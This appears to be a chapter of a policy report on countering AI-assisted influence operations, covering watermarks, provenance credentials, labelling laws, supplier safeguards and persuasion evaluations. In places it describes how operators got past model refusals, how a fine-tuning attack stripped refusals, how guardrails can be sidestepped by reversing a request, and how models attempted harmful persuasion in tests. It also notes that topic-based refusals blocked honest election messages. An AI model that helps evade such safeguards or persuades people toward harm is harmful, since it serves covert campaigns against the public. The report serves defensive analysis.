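A language model writes one token at a time and often has several good candidates for the next one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to hide a signal in these choices. Before each token, software uses the previous token and a secret rule to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. It then makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely to be chosen. The split changes from token to token, so readers see no pattern. Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the splits and count the favoured tokens, even without access to the model.

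People who don't know the rule use favoured words about half the time. If a text has $T$ words and $g$ of them are favoured, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{2\,(g - T/2)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

Suppose the watermark favours 60% of the words in a model's text, compared with 50% expected by chance, and each word is one token. A 40-word post from the model then contains 24 favoured words instead of 20, so $z = 2 \times 4/\sqrt{40}$, or about 1.3. More than one in ten human posts of that length would score as high by luck. A 1,000-word article contains 600 favoured words instead of 500, so $z = 2 \times 100/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 6.3, and fewer than one in a billion human articles of that length would score as high.

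Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a z-score threshold of 4, which about three human texts in 100,000 should exceed. If 60% of its words are favoured ones, a text needs 400 words to reach that threshold. Making the model prefer the favoured words more strongly allows detection in shorter texts, but can also make its writing worse. In one of their tests, about 80% of the tokens were favoured, and 98.4% of 200-token texts passed the threshold. The actual rate of false positives may be higher than three in 100,000, since according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), tests based on a z-score flag more unmarked texts than the theory predicts.

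A platform could pool an account's posts before testing them for a watermark, and pooling also helps classifiers. Twenty-five posts of 40 words contain 1,000 words, enough for a score of 6.3 if the same watermarked model wrote them all and the platform can run the test. The platform would have to count repeated phrases only once, because the same pair of words always gets the same result. Otherwise, an activist who repeats one slogan all day could look like a machine.

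### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, selects words through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-round example, in which the software draws eight candidates for the next word using the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely word may appear several times. A secret key and the preceding few tokens (four in the paper's experiments) are used to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 in every round. Candidates meet in pairs, the one with the higher score advances, and the software breaks ties at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next word.

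The winners tend to have high scores, so a detector with the key can average the scores over the whole text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds, because each extra round adds evidence, though less than the one before.

When each match has two candidates, the tournament leaves each word's probability unchanged on average over the random scores. To check for effects that users might notice, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared the ratings for about 20 million responses with and without the watermark. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

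Gemini has used the watermark since 2024, and Claude now has a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks in early December 2026, though the mark is not always reliable in six older ones.

A text watermark depends on the model having a real choice between words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages, code and lightly proofread text offer few such choices, so they carry little watermark signal.

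### What a text watermark can miss

A long watermarked text usually remains detectable after light editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-token text in which every token is one favoured by the watermark. Even if someone changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible, 600 favoured tokens remain and the detection score is still 6.3. A complete rewrite or a translation can remove the watermark because it replaces the words that carried it.

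When Claude translates a person's writing, the result can also carry a watermark, because Claude generates every word of it. A Kenyan activist who uses Claude to translate a speech into English could therefore publish watermarked text, while heavy rewriting might remove the watermark from a propagandist's drafts.

Open-weight models are a larger gap, since whoever runs the model controls how it picks words. Some researchers are trying to build the watermark into the model's parameters. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that, on two open-weight models, its watermark was easier to detect after paraphrasing than the other methods it tested. But developers can't add a watermark to copies already downloaded. Insikt Group concluded that the operators behind the Storm-1516 websites ran their own versions of Llama 3, so no supplier could have made them use a watermark.

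Dathathri and colleagues also warn that watermarks can be forged, which is known as spoofing. A forger could make a politician's genuine statement look machine-written, so a detected watermark is strong evidence of machine authorship but not proof.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company watermarks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key, using a published test in which a model repeats a sentence and then chooses one of four words. If there is a watermark, the preceding text should influence that choice in a consistent way. Ten versions of the test found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says carries the mark. Experiments on an open model showed that the test may have missed a watermark because some watermarks skip any stretch of text that has already appeared. If that includes text in the user's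 prompt, the test measures only unmarked words.

A redesigned test found a shift on Fable but not on two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the conditions, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of the same size. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic watermarked the two Claude models and one of them began to show a similar shift without refusing any requests. Desyatirikov thinks this favours a watermark as the explanation but leaves the cause unresolved.

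Someone with the watermark key could check text much more easily. Anthropic currently limits its text detector to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own output, so ordinary readers can't use it on a suspicious post.

### Signed histories for files

Content credentials are signed records of where a file came from. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a camera or an AI tool saves an image, it can record what made the image and when. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the image does, and signs the whole record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hash with the image. If someone has altered the image or the record, the check fails. Editing software that supports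 the standard can add its own signed entry, for example to show that someone cropped the picture.

A valid content credential is evidence about a file's history, not about the scene it shows. A photograph of a staged protest can have valid credentials, and so can a genuine photograph of a clinic queue posted with a false caption. The credential is also only as trustworthy as whoever signed it.

Credentials are easy to lose because they are stored beside the picture in the file. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or uploading it to a platform that processes images can remove them. The image then looks like one that never had credentials, so missing credentials are not a sign of forgery.

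The tools that make files have adopted the standard faster than the platforms where people see them. Camera manufacturers and photo-editing software use it, and Claude attaches credentials to the images it produces. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with content credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. That test took place before the current laws applied. In August 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) relayed an account describing AI labels on Instagram and TikTok as an early visible effect of the European rules.

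Companies can hide a watermark in each image they generate, so that some evidence remains when a platform removes the signed record. They can also keep a fingerprint of each image and compare suspicious files with it later. Neither helps much with ordinary text posts, and because plain text has nowhere to store a signed record, content credentials would rarely apply to a swarm that posts mostly text.

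### Proof that a person holds the account

Synthetic consensus depends more on how many people appear to be speaking than on who or what wrote their words. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for someone to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their identity.

The system has an issuer, a user and a service such as a social network. The issuer might be a government, a bank or a private organisation. It checks that the applicant is a person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, and the user stores the credential on a phone. When the user joins a service, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The service receives an identifier that stays the same on every visit but differs from those other services receive. The service can therefore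 stop the user from opening a second account, but can't track them on other sites. A later design study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes a system that combines such proofs with iris scans.

Proof of personhood limits each person to one verified account, so someone who wanted a thousand verified accounts would need a thousand people to obtain credentials. Credential holders could still have a language model write every post.

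Some people with proof-of-personhood credentials might rent them out. If a credential cost $30 a month, a price invented for illustration, a thousand would cost $30,000 a month. That could ruin a small spam business, but a government could easily afford it. Issuers could require frequent face scans to check that the original holder is still present, but this would be more intrusive for everyone, and a paid holder could scan their face on request. Renting does carry a risk of exposure for the campaign, since any of the holders might talk to a journalist.

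Proof of personhood also does not protect against operations that work through real people. The researchers whom Dark Clark's fake institute recruited could all have passed a personhood check.

Anonymity depends on how the issuer behaves. A zero-knowledge proof can hide a user's identity from a website, but the issuer still knows who applied. In an authoritarian state, the list of applicants alone could put people in danger, and officials could deny credentials to dissidents. Biometric systems add the risk that someone steals or misuses the data, which people can't change the way they can change a password.

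Requiring government documents would exclude people who have none, around 800 million by the World Bank's estimate. It could also shut out refugees, homeless people and people whose documents an abusive partner controls. Accepting several issuers would help them, but a person with credentials from five issuers might be able to open five accounts. A platform that accepts only one issuer lets that organisation decide who may speak there. Making the credential optional would be safer, although unverified people could still lose out if the platform showed their posts to fewer users.

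### Where an account appears to be

Platforms can also publish clues about an account without asking for proof of identity. In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where it estimates each account is based. Users soon noticed that several popular accounts posing as American supporters of Donald Trump appeared to be in other countries.

Showing an account's location directly addresses false identity. A reader who sees that a supposed Ohio factory worker posts from another continent has good reason to be suspicious, whether or not AI wrote the posts. But travel and privacy software can make the location wrong. A correct location may also have an innocent explanation, such as an American who has moved abroad. Neither case is evidence of a foreign government's involvement.

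The location display can put people at risk, and critics who write about their government from inside the country may not want to confirm where they live. X lets some users show only a broader region, which protects them but gives readers less information. An operator can also get a convincing location by renting an account from someone in the target country.

### Whether an AI label weakens a message

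Labelling laws assume that readers benefit from knowing when AI wrote something. That doesn't mean they will find it less convincing.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the effect of authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and each participant read one of them. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

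The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no detectable difference compared with no label. Labelled messages raised support by an estimated 0.11 points more than unlabelled ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The data are therefore consistent with the label reducing the effect by up to about a fifth, but not by more. Disbelief in the label can't explain the result, because 94.6% of those who saw it believed it.

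Age may matter, since the AI label reduced the message's effect among older participants by 3.13 points compared with the human label. That comparison is less relevant to the law, because human-written posts are not normally labelled as such. The experiment used evidence-heavy messages about little-known issues. Gallegos and colleagues expect an AI label to reduce the effect of personal, human-sounding appeals more, and covert accounts often use that style.

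Other studies have found that messages can be less influential when people think they came from AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them. In another, participants were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. A label made little difference when messages suited the reader's personality.

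Findings differ partly because researchers measure different things. People can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it, so Gallegos and colleagues' before-and-after ratings are better evidence about persuasion than judgements of quality. In Tomaino's experiments, participants were persuaded more when they believed they were talking to a machine.

Labels could still reduce a campaign's reach. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Getting people's attention seems to be the main obstacle for AI persuasion, so a label that makes people scroll past could weaken a campaign more than one that makes them dispute the text.

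### How often political advertisers disclose AI

A label can have an effect only if someone applies it. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that month in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of them carried no disclosure.

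The true share could be higher, because researchers are more likely to miss an AI video when nobody has labelled it. But the count does not show how many sponsors broke a law, because some used AI only in place of stock footage and American disclosure rules differ between states. The figure is better evidence of what campaigns do under patchy rules than of whether they obey a clear one. Covert operators have even less reason to disclose AI use, since a label could draw attention to accounts that they want people to mistake for their neighbours'.

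### What the law now requires

The main European rules are in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, and they apply to different parties.

| Rule | Who must act | Duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems | Tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of systems that generate content | Mark text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them | 2 August 2026 |
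| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Organisations and professionals that use AI | Label deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer a visible label, and provide a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Show available provenance data and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |

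According to the European Commission, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the AI Act's marking and labelling duties, so that grace period has ended too. California's law was due to apply in January 2026, but the legislature postponed it and added the platform duties. The law doesn't require providers to mark text, so it doesn't cover most of what a covert account posts.

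Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, explains that the EU's duty to label AI-generated text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore use AI for a first draft without a label. A covert operator could also have a person check every post, but couldn't easily name someone legally responsible without exposing the operation.

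The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can meet their legal duties. The code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company follows it. Around 190 organisations had signed by August 2026, according to Anthropic. Signatories must normally add both signed metadata and a watermark to images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata.

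The code exempts very short text from watermarking. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that the threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarks can harm the quality of shorter passages. A 40-word post would therefore be exempt. Even a 200-token text would score only 2.8 if 60% of its tokens were favoured, as in the earlier example. The code acknowledges that text watermarks are less reliable and lets companies restrict their detectors to verified experts. Detectors that work without a watermark don't count as a substitute under the code, which describes them as immature.

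Each company's detector recognises only that company's mark, so a journalist would have to try several detectors. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together in some form by 2 February 2027. It only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, which is weaker than the rule California will introduce in January.

The European Commission's code of practice requires organisations that publish AI content to use labels that people notice immediately. Creative and satirical works can disclose deepfakes less obtrusively, and media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

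Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, thinks the rules can improve accountability but can't deal with foreign interference on their own. They will probably work best on companies with offices, customers and a reputation to protect, and will be hardest to enforce against an anonymous operator running an open-weight model abroad.

### What an honest label leaves out

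Suppose the forty invented neighbours from the vaccination example post about their boosters, and every post carries an accurate AI label. Readers learn that a model wrote the posts, but not that one operator runs all forty accounts, who is paying, or what the sponsor wants. Posts by forty real people who had asked a chatbot for help writing them could carry the same labels.

The watermark can't connect the posts to one customer either, because Anthropic designed it so that nobody can trace a text to a user or an organisation. This protects people who use Claude to write about their health or criticise their employer, but investigators therefore need account records to find the sponsor.

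A label does not show whether a message was selected by testing drafts on a simulated audience, because the draft that did best carries the same kind of mark as the rejected ones. The simulated audience's answers may also carry a watermark, but the operator has no reason to publish them.

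## Safeguards at the companies that supply the models

If an operator runs a simulated audience on a hosted model, the company hosting the model receives the drafts, the simulated reader's profile and the request to compare the drafts, while the platform where the message is posted receives only the winning draft.

The supplier may also see a campaign before it starts, when social media platforms have no coordinated posts to detect. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a surveillance platform aimed at social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The customer, whom Anthropic linked to an intelligence vendor called S2T, had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used its later stages on real targets.

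Suppliers use a series of controls to recognise what the text they receive is for, but operators have found ways past most of them.

### From usage rules to shared indicators

Usage rules define what counts as misuse. Anthropic's prohibit coordinated inauthentic behaviour, as well as building dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents.

The model applies some of these rules by refusing requests. In the Central African radio case, the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out that the scoring system for the station's staff was politically weighted, the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and went on scoring. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a dossier as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording. The first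 refusal may have protected someone's life, but none of these responses stopped an operation. A model mostly judges each request on its own, and a campaign's purpose is often clear only across many requests.

Classifiers check the traffic for signs of that purpose, scoring conversations and passing suspicious ones on for review. After each investigation, Anthropic adds detectors for that operation's behaviour. For example, the Bangladeshi operator's program repeatedly sent the same kind of batch request, a pattern that is easier to recognise than any single headline.

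Investigators then work out who is behind an account. OpenAI (2025) says it looks at patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model. Even innocent requests can give an operator away. For example, one group had ChatGPT polish its work reports, which showed OpenAI how the operators thought about their own security. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversation. A supplier that refused every doubtful request at once would learn less about its customers, so refusing early can hinder investigation.

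Anthropic identified nine influence operations, seven through its own detection and investigations and two through outside tips. That is encouraging, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many operations the company missed.

The companies usually respond by banning the account, which delays the operator but often does little else. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier.

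Sharing indicators can do more lasting damage to a campaign. These are details such as web domains, account names and server addresses, which platforms can search for on their own systems. Anthropic found that the French agency's 70 or so news sites all ran on the same deployment, and it passed on the identifier that links them. A platform that receives the identifier can look for the whole network instead of waiting to detect abuse from each site.

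### Second-order guardrails

All these controls work best when the operator asks for something objectionable. An operator can simulate an audience without making such a request, as GPT-4's ranking of anti-vaccine posts showed.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues responded to that result by proposing second-order guardrails against such rankings, but suggested that researchers and content moderators should still be allowed to make them. They also disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bickley supports the general idea of these guardrails and argues that protection may need to extend to ranking, optimising and targeting harmful persuasion.

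The Chinese espionage case in Syria shows that existing refusals are inconsistent. Claude declined several requests, including one for fake personas on a large scale, but agreed to check deceptive messages in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. It also drafted some of the outreach, so it did not simply refuse to write messages while agreeing to assess them. Still, the case shows that an operator can get an assessment of a deceptive message from a model that refuses other parts of the same job.

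There seems to be no public test of whether leading models now refuse to rank harmful messages. The closest evidence comes from El and Zou, who found that OpenAI's training service rejected only their election messages. It apparently rejected them because of their topic, so it would probably have stopped an honest election campaign too.

A proper test would be easy to design. Researchers could ask a model to rank old posts whose effects they have already measured, on behalf of different customers. They would need to report how often the model refuses a propagandist, how often it refuses a health agency, and how accurately it ranks the posts when it complies. Accuracy matters because a model that complies with every request but ranks posts no better than chance poses little danger.

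### When a health agency asks the same question

A health agency and a propagandist could send a model the same request and get the same answer. Each might submit 50 false posts about a vaccine and ask which would put the most people off getting it. The agency would use the answer to decide which posts to rebut first, and the propagandist to decide which to publish.

Model suppliers can't distinguish legitimate message testing from a manipulative campaign by the wording of a request. A ranking from most reassuring to most alarming contains the same information as the reverse ranking, so a user could get around a guardrail that reacts to the direction of the question by reversing it. A stated purpose doesn't help much either, since anyone can claim to work for a health agency. Bickley recommends simulating how different groups would respond to several versions of a vaccination message to plan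 experiments, which is a sensible use but also the third step of a simulation-based persuasion campaign.

Nearly all such requests will be legitimate, so even a fairly accurate classifier can flag far more legitimate requests than covert ones. Suppose a supplier gets 100,000 requests a week to compare health messages, and 50 come from covert campaigns. A classifier that catches 80% of the covert requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 40 covert requests and 1,999 legitimate ones. Blocking every flagged request would therefore stop about 50 legitimate requests for each covert one.

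The customer's other activity is a better guide. If a customer ranks vaccine posts and also asks for invented biographies, scraped profiles and tools to run hundreds of accounts, it is probably not a health agency. Even this can fail, as when the Kenyan operator used one template, word for word, for covert political posts and for promoting shops.

The remaining option is the permissions that Hewitt and colleagues suggested. A supplier could verify an organisation once, then let it rank harmful material freely. A university hospital would pass verification quickly, but three volunteers rebutting rumours in a Kenyan language might not, and they may need the tool more. The fairest version would exempt ordinary slogans and require verification only for ranking large sets of false claims about subjects such as medicines or voting procedures, though someone would still have to decide which claims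 are false.

### Testing whether models agree to persuade

Researchers have tested the simpler question of whether a model will argue for something harmful when told to. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 statements in six categories, from harmless opinions to incitement to murder, and told the model under test to persuade a user of each one. GPT-4o played the user, who started out disagreeing, and also judged whether each of the model's replies was an attempt to persuade.

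Researchers counted attempts at persuasion rather than successes, because nobody could ethically test arguments for mass murder on people and because an argument that fails on one reader may work on another. The automated judge agreed with human labels 84% of the time overall and 77% on the most harmful topics.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but when asked to help directly with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training evidently covered helping with harmful acts much better than persuading people to commit them. A fine-tuning attack through OpenAI's own training service also cut GPT-4o's refusal rates for persuasion on these topics from between 9% and 39% to at most 2%.

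The team repeated the test on newer models in February 2026 and reported the results in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on almost all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a plainer prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's figure was 75%, and it dropped to about 25% when the researchers let the model reason for longer before answering.

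All three models are now out of date, but the jump between two Gemini versions is still informative. Bickley warns that scientists can't repeat findings when a company changes or retires a model without notice. Safety tests have the same weakness, so a good result applies only to the version and settings tested and may not hold for the next release.

The topics that matter most for influence operations are also less extreme, because a covert campaign is more likely to argue about electricity prices, immigration or a president's honesty. In the 2025 test, most models attempted persuasion on nearly every controversial topic, which is reasonable, since people have good reasons to ask for the best case for a carbon tax. In the 2026 test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements about undermining human control of AI.

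*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, measures whether models succeed at persuasion rather than whether they will attempt it. In its tests, ten models tried to change a simulated voter's attitude and then its vote.

| Task | Least successful model | Most successful models |
|---|---|---|
| Move the voter's attitude in the intended direction | Doubao Seed 1.8, 82.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 98.8% |
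| Change the vote | GPT-5.2, 65.3% | Doubao Seed 1.8, 94.4% |

The voter was a language model, and such figures would be astonishing for human voters. The first task also counted any movement in the intended direction as success. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the results to language models' tendency to comply with whoever is talking to them. They trained two models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour, and cut the average shift in opinion by 62% in one and 49% in the other. This training protects AI agents, not people, and it might even help a campaigner, because a simulated audience that is harder to persuade is more useful for testing messages.

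*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers told the models they could lie but left the companies' standard guardrails in place. Several leading models substantially raised belief in the conspiracies, and participants trusted AI more after talking to a model that promoted a conspiracy than after talking to a model that debunked one.

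GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Models that did comply were much less effective when instructed to give only accurate information, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. The accuracy instruction is attractive because a supplier could apply it without deciding which opinions are acceptable. It would be less effective against a campaign that selects true but one-sided facts, and would have no effect on one that only asks a model to rank drafts.

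GPT-5.2 refused nearly all requests to promote conspiracy theories, while GPT-5.1 refused only 15% to 20% of requests in a separate study. The two studies used different prompts and topics, so the difference can't all be credited to the newer model. A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories can still argue energetically about almost anything else. In the Shanghai tests, GPT-5.2 moved the simulated voter's attitude 82.6% of the time.

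### Manipulation in the companies' safety frameworks

The largest developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and describe what they will do if a model has them. They disagree about whether to include persuasion.

| Document | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Removed persuasion from the tracked risks and left it to rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and misuse investigations |
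| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in high-stakes settings |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | Acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but considered it too poorly understood to include |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that signatories must assess |

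There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's choice. These frameworks suit abilities that become dangerous at some threshold, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and persuasion has no obvious threshold. GPT-4 could already rank anti-vaccine posts usefully, and the harm depends on who uses the ranking and how many people they can reach. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and it also relies on usage rules and investigators to act against influence operations.

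But a framework also requires a company to measure something before release, which investigators can't do. Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show that such measurement is useful but difficult. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors, but reported no evidence that it was better at it. On average, the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish a real increase from chance. Kowal and colleagues think a real increase is more likely. A larger sample would have reduced the uncertainty.

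The EU code defines harmful manipulation broadly enough to cover targeting large populations with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed it, so for European purposes OpenAI has to assess a risk that it no longer tracks under its own framework. The code gives companies considerable freedom to choose their tests, and a test that measured only how well a model argues would miss how well it predicts which argument will work.

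### Open-weight models

None of the controls described so far reaches an open-weight model on private hardware, and whoever runs it can even train the refusals away.

Liu, Yu and colleagues cite data showing that open models accounted for about a third of use in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. This figure measures popularity more than unsupervised use, because whoever hosts the models that OpenRouter's customers reach could monitor that use much as OpenAI monitors ChatGPT. Monitoring is harder when an operator runs a model on private machines, as the one behind the Storm-1516 websites apparently did.

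For message testing, a second-order guardrail on hosted models removes only the advantage they have over the best open model. With the earlier formula for selection gain, the loss to the campaign is

$$\Delta G = (\rho_{\text{hosted}} - \rho_{\text{open}})\,\sigma\,e_n$$

A campaign might have 100 drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and use the one a model predicts will work best. If a hosted model's predictions have a correlation of 0.49 with the true effects, as GPT-4's did for the vaccine posts, the expected gain over the average draft is 1.23 points. A guardrail that makes the campaign switch to an open model, with an assumed correlation of 0.40, reduces that gain to 1.00 points. Prominent open-weight models also predicted the American survey experiments well, so the real difference could be smaller.

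Second-order guardrails are unlikely to stop a competent state agency, which can run models on its own machines, but that is a weaker reason for having no such guardrails at all. Russian, Iranian and Chinese operators have repeatedly been found using American companies' services despite the risk of exposure, presumably because they find hosted models better or more convenient. Each operator who stays gives investigators a chance to find the campaign. A guardrail strict enough to drive them all to private machines would remove that chance, while only slightly reducing what they gain from using simulated audiences to select messages.

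### Several suppliers and borrowed accounts

An operator can also split the work among several suppliers. The "Stop News" group used other companies' AI tools to make its videos, and the Bangladeshi operator probably took image descriptions written by Claude to another company's model. If one supplier's model writes the drafts and another's ranks them, neither supplier has much reason to investigate, because the first sees some political copywriting and the second sees what looks like market research.

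Sharing indicators helps once one company has found suspicious activity, as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operator did. But companies share only what they have already judged suspicious, and when an operator splits work among several companies' models, no part looks suspicious on its own. Pooling raw traffic would solve this problem but would severely harm users' privacy.

Account checks can also fail. Anthropic's report describes intruders who used AI access keys stolen from other organisations, one of them for about three weeks. To the supplier, this traffic appears to come from the victim, which may be a well-regarded company that would pass any verification for special permissions.

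### Privacy

Judging customers by their overall activity works better than judging single requests, but it is more intrusive. To decide whether someone ranking vaccine posts is a propagandist, an investigator may have to read weeks of that person's other conversations, which can include medical questions, family quarrels and drafts of a complaint about an employer. At the error rates in the earlier example, most people flagged for review would have done nothing wrong.

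The danger is greater for people who live under repressive governments. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities where it considers this appropriate. It had good grounds to stop the MEK-linked network, but a classifier could confuse a peaceful dissident who uses several pseudonymous accounts with such a network. The dissident would then depend entirely on the company's judgement about what to disclose and to whom.

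Suppliers can reduce the harm monitoring does to privacy by having software screen conversations first, limiting which employees may read flagged ones, and deleting data they don't need. These measures don't remove the conflict between privacy and detecting misuse, because running a model privately protects both dissidents and propagandists by hiding what they do with it.

### Private judgement of political speech

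When a company bans political customers, it decides which campaigns may use a powerful tool. It writes the rule, gathers the evidence and imposes the penalty without needing prior approval from a court or elected body. Outsiders can't check the decisive evidence because it consists of private conversations.

The companies reply that they act against deception, whatever opinion it serves. OpenAI defines covert influence operations by their hidden identity and intentions, and Anthropic's definition is also based on the intent to deceive or covertly influence. Anthropic's list of cases gives the companies' claim some support, since it includes supporters of a government in Kenya, supporters of an ousted party in Bangladesh, and both the Iranian state and its exiled opponents. Publishing the cases also lets outsiders check part of the work, since anyone can visit a fake news site or look up its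 registration date.

The reply is convincing for fake newsrooms and stolen identities, but less so for refusals, which depend on content. When a model declines to promote a conspiracy theory, somebody has decided what counts as one, and officials have sometimes used that label to dismiss claims that later turned out to be true. A second-order guardrail would require similar decisions about which persuasion is harmful.

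Company reports may also leave out some countries' operations. None of the nine campaigns in Anthropic's report originated in the United States, though the US military has run covert campaigns and wants software to automate them. American operators may have used other tools, or Anthropic may have found nothing or chosen not to publish what it found. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the company's records.

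## Platform duties, outside audits and law

Once an operation starts publishing, the platforms that carry its posts are in the best position to limit it. Most of what they do is voluntary, though European law now requires some of it. American law leaves the government little power to impose similar requirements.

### What a platform can do to a live campaign

Platforms start by making accounts harder to get. They may ask for a working phone number, or for further proof of identity after an unusual login. They also set rate limits, which cap how often an account can post or follow others. An operator who wants to publish 10,000 posts a day needs only ten accounts if each can post 1,000 times a day, but 500 if each can post 20 times. Those additional accounts leave many more shared traces for a coordination detector to find.

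If a platform has doubts about an account, it can rank the account's posts lower instead of removing them. Doing so can also mislead a campaign that learns from live reactions. An operator whose post reaches 50 people instead of 5,000 may blame the wording and drop a message that would have worked. Operators who rely on a simulated audience are harder to mislead this way, because they compare drafts before publishing any. Secret demotion is also unfair to real users demoted by mistake, since they can't appeal. The EU therefore generally requires platforms to tell users about demotions and give reasons, which also alerts covert operators.

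Takedowns are more decisive but often come late. On 20 October 2026, a probable deepfake accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, and suspending the account did not correct their answers.

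Advert libraries show people outside the company which adverts ran and who paid for them, but they never include accounts that post for free. Public reports can cover such accounts, though their value depends on how much the platform discloses.

### The 200,000 accounts on X

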